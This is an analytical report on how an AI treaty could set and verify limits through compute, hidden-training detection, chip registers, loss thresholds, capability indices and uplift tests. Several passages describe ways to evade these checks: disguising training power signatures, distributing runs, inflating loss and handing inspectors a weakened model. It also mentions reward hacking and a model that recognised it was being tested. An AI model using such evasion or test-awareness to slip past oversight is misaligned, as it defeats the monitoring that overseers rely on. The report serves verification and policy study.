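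Inspectors could get much better evidence by repeating part of the training. The developer saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals and logs the data used in between. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, load the snapshot from the start of each, train on the logged data and compare the result with the next snapshot. If 5% of the logged intervals are fake, inspectors who repeat 60 of them have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one fake. With 1,000 intervals in the log, that takes 6% of the original compute. Inspectors must also confirm that the log starts from random weights, since a developer could hide half the training by starting the log from a half-trained model.

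Repeating the training means handling the developer's weights and data, so it has to be done on a cluster that both sides trust. Ansari rates this kind of proof as still needing research and development. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips.

A tamper-proof meter inside each chip would remove much of the need for records. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and Ansari notes that they are accessible through firmware. One proposed replacement is a second processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, that monitors everything going in and out and erases its secret keys if someone breaks the seal. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years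 before enough chips have them. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed even more about whether hardware checks could work between rival states, with views ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### Hidden training on known chips

A company could declare that a data centre only answers users' questions and then train a model there. The building's power use might reveal the training. In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate in step, exchange results and start again, so power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to follow this rhythm as its pace drifts. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two power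 readings a second.

They also tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step succeeded. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, it also took 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. At those rates, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve only as much as an open run of 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

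Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a closer measurement on real hardware, using a sensor around the cable that powers a chip. The monitor used a statistical model fitted to recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything unlike them. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors placed one on each of 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once. They would also have to supervise the first recording, because an operator who secretly trains a model during it can make training look normal. The monitor may then miss later training runs without any sign of a fault.

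Reinforcement learning is harder to catch this way, because much of its compute goes into writing practice attempts, which is inference. In the earlier example of a developer who keeps one attempt in eight, writing accounts for 16 of every 22 steps, or almost three-quarters of the run's compute. The developer could do that part in a data centre declared for inference and the learning somewhere else. An inspector measuring power use at the declared site would find only inference, which is permitted there. To detect the training run, the inspector would need to know what the model was writing and who received it, which is much more intrusive than reading a meter.

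### Looking for chips that nobody declared

Very large data centres are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre satellite images can practically detect holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. A site that size has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that look out of place on such a small building. An image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

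The table below compares how visible a site is with how long it would take to reach two training thresholds if it ran at 40% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| H100s on the site | Visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 10 months |
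| 100 | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years |

A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore pass the EU's threshold in less than a year. If the threshold were lowered to 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster small enough to fit in a shipping container could reach it.

Sales records can help inspectors identify who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. An inspector who knows who owns the chips may still not know where they are, so several proposals add a register of serial numbers and locations.

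Chips could confirm their locations by answering coded messages from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. A register is easier to start with new chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need.

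These methods are at very different stages.

| Method | What it can check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer records and cloud billing | Declared runs, large customers | Available now |
| On-site inspection | Any known site | Available now |
| Satellite images | Unknown sites above about 10,000 H100s | Available now |
| Chip register and location checks | Whether chips have gone missing | Needs engineering, little new research |
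| Power sensors | Hidden training on known chips | Simulations and small experiments |
| Repeating parts of a run | Declared runs | Research, with a pilot on one rack |
| Tamper-proof meters and off-switches in chips | Declared and hidden runs | Research |

The methods available now suit a government that regulates companies on its own territory. The United States and China would want to check each other, and Ansari finds that the most important mechanisms for that are also the least mature. But Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is already running trials on H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

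### Listing clusters instead of runs

A treaty could also list the hardware itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, do this alongside their ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Their draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defines a "covered chip cluster", which as an annex entry would read roughly as follows:

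> This entry covers any set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents (15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second) or a combined memory of more than 1,280 gigabytes. The chips must also be in the same place, have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network.

Owners may keep such a cluster only in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Each country has 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner cannot write off chips and repair them later. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its operator must switch it off.

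An inspector can apply this test by counting chips and reading their specifications, without asking what anyone has trained. The draft's limits on training still require a count of FLOP. The total is the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so developers cannot lower it by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

The phrase "in the same place" is less precise. One of the draft's examples is three eight-chip servers in the same building, which suggests that the building is the unit. The definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and may cover other hardware that people can adapt for AI. A high-end gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so an internet café with 54 of them would exceed the memory limit, even if nobody there had ever trained a model. Scher and colleagues intend to spare hobbyists and leave the exact definition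 of an AI chip to an annex, which would need to address cases like the café.

### What 16 chips can do

The draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s, each performing 990 trillion operations per second, together perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, a run reaches 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. A small group could therefore reach the lower limit on unmonitored chips but would find the upper one impractical.

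These times assume that the chips run at their top 16-bit speed throughout, which no real training run achieves. Scher and colleagues get the same figures by assuming 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's top speed. They call this realistic but optimistic. Other assumptions change the result considerably.

| Arithmetic and utilisation | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
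|---|---|---|
| 4-bit at 50% (newer chips only) | 3.7 days | 1 year |
| 8-bit at 50%, or 16-bit at 100% | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 8-bit at 40% | 9.1 days | 2.5 years |
| 16-bit at 50% | 14.6 days | 4 years |
| 16-bit at 40% | 18 days | 5 years |

The draft's limit on post-training is weaker. It forbids more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models, an amount that 16 H100s can reach in 73 days at full use or six months at 40% use. Someone could therefore break the limit by further training a strong open-weight model on a cluster that inspectors have no right to visit. The cluster limit would have to fall to one or two chips for this to take two years as well.

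### Spreading a run over many small sites

A developer could also use several small sites at once. Training normally needs fast connections because the chips exchange results at every step. A newer approach called DiLoCo gives each site its own copy of the model. The sites train separately for many steps, average their changes and continue from the result. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that this cuts communication by a factor of up to 500, for models of up to 10 billion parameters. It adds that researchers have mostly compared how well the resulting models predict text and know less about how they perform on tasks.

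At that size, the draft's bandwidth limit is no obstacle. An ordinary one-gigabit connection can send ten billion 16-bit parameters, or 160 gigabits, in under three minutes. One such project, INTELLECT-1, needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes, according to Ansari. Eight sites with 16 H100s each, running at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, not counting any delay from the slower connections. The chips would cost about $4 million at 2025 prices. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), recent advances in such methods have made large training runs on scattered hardware more feasible.

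Such a run would still be illegal, because chips that work together over a network count as one cluster wherever they are, but it would be hard to find. The memory limit helps a little. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. That rules out a full copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, unless the developer finds ways to save memory or split the model between sites. But an 80-billion-parameter model would fit, and training it on two trillion tokens would take almost 10²⁴ FLOP.

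Supporters of chip-based verification also argue that a run over eight sites needs 128 chips, which someone has to buy, install and maintain. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records with whistleblowers and undercover operations against illegal dealers. They would also let the treaty body lower the limit to eight H100-equivalents, and their draft treaty bans research into distributed training that would help people evade monitoring.

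These measures seem reasonably effective against a company or a criminal group. A government that wanted to cheat would control the domestic sales records and the police, so the other side would have to depend on intelligence and on people willing to talk.

### Existing chips and falling compute needs

New chips will soon outnumber those already in use, so some plans would track only new production. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Even half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count is about 100,000, and that many H100s running at 40% of top speed could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, but they cannot rule out a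 hidden one.

The draft's timetable reflects how much harder small clusters are to find. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering everything down to 16 would take two years. Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so an untracked stock loses value if new chips can't replenish it, but a country that hid 100,000 chips would have plenty of time to use them before then.

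Better training methods also weaken the limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a cluster limit that starts at 16 H100-equivalents must drop to about five after the first year, two after the second and less than one after the third to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues accept this and warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research into more efficient training instead, so their cluster entry depends on a second entry that is much harder to check.

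The price of a given amount of computing falls by a factor of 1.35 a year, according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues. At that rate, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost about $500,000 in 2025 would cost around $110,000 in 2030 and $25,000 in 2035. A limit that now affects almost no individuals would then cover equipment that a small business could afford, just as the US export limit of the 1990s came to cover an Apple desktop computer.

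## Listing a general measure of ability: pretraining loss and capability indices

Better training methods weaken every limit on compute, because such a limit covers only what goes into a model. An annex could instead limit the model's general ability. One measure of this is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Another is a capability index, which combines the finished model's results on many tests into one score. In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public over whether loss could serve as a shared limit.

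### How to calculate loss

During pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, 10% gives 2.30 and certainty gives zero. Loss is the average over all *n* tokens of a text:

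loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = exp(loss)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

These figures depend on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of English (a byte stores one letter). The models predict it equally well, each giving the whole text a probability of *e*⁻²⁰⁰. One company's tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens, and the other's cuts it into 400.

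| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 1.65 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A loss limit of 0.6 per token would ban company B's model and allow company A's, although they are equally good. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any shared limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and measuring loss per byte instead of per token does so. Even one company's figures can mix tokenizers. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's published chart may not correct for the change.

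Loss per byte still depends on the text used to measure it. Program code is more predictable than a novel, and a Chinese character usually takes three bytes. A model also does better on text that resembles its training data. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did not use loss on a fixed text to compare models they had trained on different datasets. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of open-weight models on three mixes of web text, code and other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, but results on single datasets sometimes agreed less well, so a treaty would need a broad mix.

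### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He regards pretraining as building a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space, and he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage.

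He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He gave no figure for the first limit, but expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test.

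Models may soon reach that range. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 in November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to the published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken about 17 months.

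Loss has one main advantage over compute, which is that it reflects better algorithms. When a new method makes a compute threshold too high, a loss threshold still marks the same quality of pretraining. This holds whether people or AI systems discovered the method, and Pachocki wants a benchmark that works however much of the research AI does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss now reflects ability much better than total training compute does. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, even with no restriction on its research.

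Loss has other advantages for a treaty. It does not reach a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and it may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. A developer can also measure it during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, and stop when it falls to the limit.

But nobody knows in advance which abilities appear at which loss. Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 range. A committee setting a loss threshold would therefore be guessing, as it would with a compute threshold.

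### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. His comparisons use both companies' models and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI devised. The table shows the loss and index figures that 机器之心 reports from his charts, alongside public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

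| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (May 2024 version) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

Each company measures loss on its own text, so the two companies' losses are on different scales. At OpenAI, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Epoch AI's public scores also rank o3 higher, at 144 to 149, compared with 131 to 139 for GPT-4.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability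 but no upper bound.

Loss and the index have also sped up at different times. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was barely moving. Since February 2026 the loss has been falling about seven times faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. If so, a committee could not use a fixed formula to convert a loss limit into a level of ability.

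The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers can make loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or use a method that does not predict the next token. The model could be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers do not pay for low loss, so a worse figure does not hurt the developer. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

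A milder version would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose a particular symbol makes up one in every 1,000 tokens of the test text, and the model normally gives it a probability of one in three. If the developer trains the model to give it one in 10²² instead, the loss on that token rises from 1.1 to about 51, and the average loss rises by 0.05. That would move a model from 0.68 to 0.73 on OpenAI's scale and hide about four months of progress at the current rate. An inspector who looked at the loss on each token would notice this, but a change to the learning rate would be much harder to spot or to prove dishonest.

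The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards riskier training. They might train a smaller pretrained model with much more reinforcement learning, or move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage. Kaplan worries about this because intense training for reward amplifies mistakes in how developers set the reward. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a flaw in one can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people intended.

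Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. This is weak evidence for a treaty because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan notes that Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

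However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve too. On balance, he considers it more dangerous to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Whether he is right depends on monitors keeping up with the models, and nobody has yet shown that they will.

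Developers could also spend a pause finding better ways to train, then advance very quickly when the limit was lifted. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes this problem from Anthropic's reply. Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection in a comment under Davidmanheim's post and prefers caps on compute, which would also slow the search for better training methods. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add an index score for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

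### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how far models improve when their loss stays the same. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to one trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer, then fitted a straight-line formula:

index score = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date in years

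Here *c*, the yearly improvement at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year. The ratio is 52% (interval 35% to 75%), so a cap on loss would have left open-weight developers with roughly half their usual rate of progress. After two years under such a cap, models would have gained 13.8 points instead of 26.6. That is about the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

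The formula explains 90% of the variation in the 19 models' scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code instead of web text. Ivanov is unsure whether it would apply to the leading companies under a real cap. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and talent into post-training, so progress might slow by less than half. Distillation may mean that progress would slow by more than half, because some open-weight models probably learned from stronger closed models that a cap would have prevented. The estimate also assumes that nobody manipulates the figures.

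The result means that a loss threshold also becomes outdated, because post-training keeps improving. To hold the permitted level of ability constant, an annex committee would have to keep raising the minimum permitted loss, which would ban the pretraining of models that had been legal a year earlier.

### Wording and checking a loss entry

With an invented figure, an entry might read:

> This entry covers any pretrained model with a loss below 0.17 per byte on the treaty body's reference text. The text is a fixed mix of prose and code in several languages, written after the model's training data ends. The treaty body keeps it secret until the test. The developer must submit the model before reinforcement learning begins, and again after any further training in text prediction.

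The text is kept secret because a developer who wants to stay outside this entry would use an early copy to make its model predict the text badly. Examiners normally hide test questions for the opposite reason, to stop people from learning the answers.

The test takes little compute. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters over ten million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about an hour and a half on one H100 at 40% of top speed. Making sure that the developer submits the right model is harder. Inspectors cannot recover the pretraining loss from the finished product, since post-training changes how a model predicts text. They would need the pretrained weights and proof that the product came from them, which again means repeating parts of the training from saved snapshots.

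### How a capability index works

An index avoids some of these problems by testing the finished model. Any single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is useful only for a short time. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, is typical. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

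Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined about 40 benchmarks to compare around 200 models. They used a form of item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different papers. Each model has an ability *A*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, the predicted score is:

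score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions match the actual results as closely as possible. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. Only differences in ability matter, so the numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI's public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

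With a slope of 0.1, for example, the formula gives these scores on an easy and a hard benchmark:

| Model's ability | Benchmark of difficulty 140 | Benchmark of difficulty 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 5% |
| 180 | 98% | 50% |
| 190 | 99% | 73% |

The two strongest models score almost the same on the easy benchmark, and a few faulty questions would hide the difference. On the hard benchmark, their scores differ by 23 percentage points. An index can therefore stay useful after its older benchmarks become too easy, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones and enough models are tested on both old and new benchmarks to link them.

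The index can also help in setting and revising compute thresholds. Ho and colleagues combined it with data on training compute and estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls around sixfold a year, twice the rate in the earlier examples. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP would need less than 5 × 10²² three years later. In simulations, their method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, so an annex committee could use it to decide when to revise its thresholds.

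### Whether a treaty could use an index

An index entry needs more detail than a single number, because a model's score depends on how testers run it:

> This entry covers any AI model, released or not, that scores above 180 on the treaty's capability index. The score is the highest that the treaty body's testers obtain with the developer's best tools and up to one million tokens of reasoning per question. The treaty body publishes the list of benchmarks and the scoring formula once a year.

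The margin of error would cause disputes. If the threshold had been 150 in late 2025, Epoch AI's figures would have put GPT-5.1 above it at 150.25 and Claude Opus 4.5 below it at 149.93. Their likely ranges were 148.8 to 152.0 and 146.6 to 152.6, so the data could not show which was stronger. For a duty to report, the committee could cover any model whose range reaches the threshold. A ban would need a clearer rule, since a developer could lose an expensive model over a fraction of a point.

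The choice of benchmarks also affects the score. Anthropic's version of the index draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. *Epoch AI*, an online note on the research group, explains that few results link the internal and public tests, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared directly. Kaplan's comparison also used Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. A rival government would not accept an index that depends on one company's private tests and would want a say over which skills count.

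Some evaluators prefer a unit that is easier to interpret. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. A treaty could set a limit of, say, 40 hours. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Measuring time horizons also requires longer tasks as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR in November, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

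Developers can inflate a model's benchmark scores by training for the benchmarks without making the model better at other work. A treaty limit would instead reward low scores. Kaplan argues that a low score is harder to fake than a high loss, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or deliberately deceive the testers, and auditors have a better chance of catching deception. This argument is convincing for a company that depends on customers, but a state laboratory has no product to spoil and could give inspectors a weakened copy while keeping the real model.

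Inspectors would also need access to models that are not on sale. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. An entry that applied only at release would miss the internal model, which could already be helping to build its successor. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and a treaty would have to make similar access compulsory.

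An index threshold marks the same level of ability even as training becomes more efficient, because the index measures the result of training. But the best models will soon pass it. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure Ivanov cites, that the best models gain 16.6 points a year, so a threshold set ten points above the current best would last about seven months. The chemical convention's procedure for changing its schedules normally takes about nine months.

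A general score can also miss the specific danger a treaty is meant to address. Two models could both score 180, one because it excels at mathematics and the other because it excels at finding flaws in software. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies ability. Such a number may be good enough for deciding which models to examine, but the committee would still need tests for specific dangers before deciding what to ban.

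## Listing dangerous capabilities defined by tests

An annex could also define entries by dangerous capabilities instead of by compute or a general score. For example, an entry could cover any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. AI companies already have thresholds of this kind in their safety policies, and in August 2026 OpenAI slowed its training partly because a new model seemed close to one. But each company interprets its own thresholds. A treaty would need a test whose result rival governments would accept, and most of the drafting would go into specifying that test.

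### A specimen entry

Evaluators call the extra success that people achieve with a model's help its "uplift", and the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation". An entry based on uplift might read:

> This entry covers any AI model that at least doubles the share of novices who complete the treaty body's biology test and raises that share by at least ten percentage points. The test consists of planning and laboratory tasks that need the same general skills as making a weapon but use harmless materials. The treaty body keeps the tasks secret and replaces them every year. A laboratory accredited by the treaty body runs the test, and the developer neither chooses nor pays it. The laboratory recruits 400 adults with some university science but no laboratory training, and divides them at random into two equal groups. One group uses the internet and the model, and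 the other uses the internet without any AI. The judges do not know which group a participant belongs to. The model has every tool that its developer offers or that the public can obtain, and may use up to $1,000 of computing per participant per day. The developer supplies a version that does not refuse requests, and the laboratory has six weeks to improve the model's instructions and fine-tune it. A result lasts six months, or until the developer changes the weights, the tools or the budget it offers users.

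Each clause can change the outcome. Suppose 5% of novices complete the test without AI, 12% with last year's models and 18% with a new one. The new model multiplies the success rate by 3.6 compared with no AI, but by only 1.5 compared with last year's models, which keeps it off the list. If testers always used the previous generation as the baseline, small improvements could add up to far more than the threshold without any model being listed. Keeping AI away from the comparison group avoids this, though testers would have to block the AI-written answers that search engines now show.

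A test with more participants gives a more precise result. If 20 of 200 people succeed without the model and 40 of 200 succeed with it, the best estimate is that the model doubles the success rate, but the 95% range runs from 1.2 to 3.3 times. Halving that uncertainty takes about four times as many people. As with an index score, a committee might accept the wide range when imposing a duty to report but require the whole range to lie above the pass mark before imposing a ban.

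Drafters also have to decide whether safeguards count. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define a capability threshold by a model's abilities together with adequate safeguards, and a red line as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The specimen leaves out safeguards because they can be removed by someone who steals or downloads the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety test of a released model is weak evidence about its modified copies, since a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals.

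### The case for naming the danger

A test of this kind, like a capability index, measures the result of training, so distillation and the other ways of staying below a compute threshold do not help a developer avoid it. Better training methods do not make the pass mark obsolete either, because the skills a poisoner or hacker needs change much more slowly than the cost of training an AI.

The entry also excludes models that lack the ability. A company could train an enormous model for translation or weather forecasting without extra duties, as long as the model could not help make weapons. This matters most for bans, where few false positives are acceptable.

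Governments may also find it easier to agree on a named danger. They can debate whether help with biological weapons is unacceptable without first agreeing on what 10²⁵ FLOP or an index score of 180 implies. In Schuett and colleagues' 2024 survey of 166 experts, participants disagreed about the role of compute thresholds but widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and that stay valid as technology changes. Capability tests hold up well as technology changes but are hard for outsiders to verify.

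### What companies leave to judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each set a threshold for the danger that the specimen covers. The table uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Company | What a model must be able to do | Baseline | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons | Not fixed | None |
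| OpenAI ("High") | Give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Give actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Reference scenarios | None |

OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids the problem of small steps, but none of the three specifies how many people the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a discussion forum, points out that OpenAI's wording could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with a basic technical background, that range runs from 100 possible weapon makers to a million.

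A published numerical threshold does not always make clear whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk. It still applied its stricter protections, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The fivefold threshold was also impossible to reach in this trial, because five times 25% is more than 100%.

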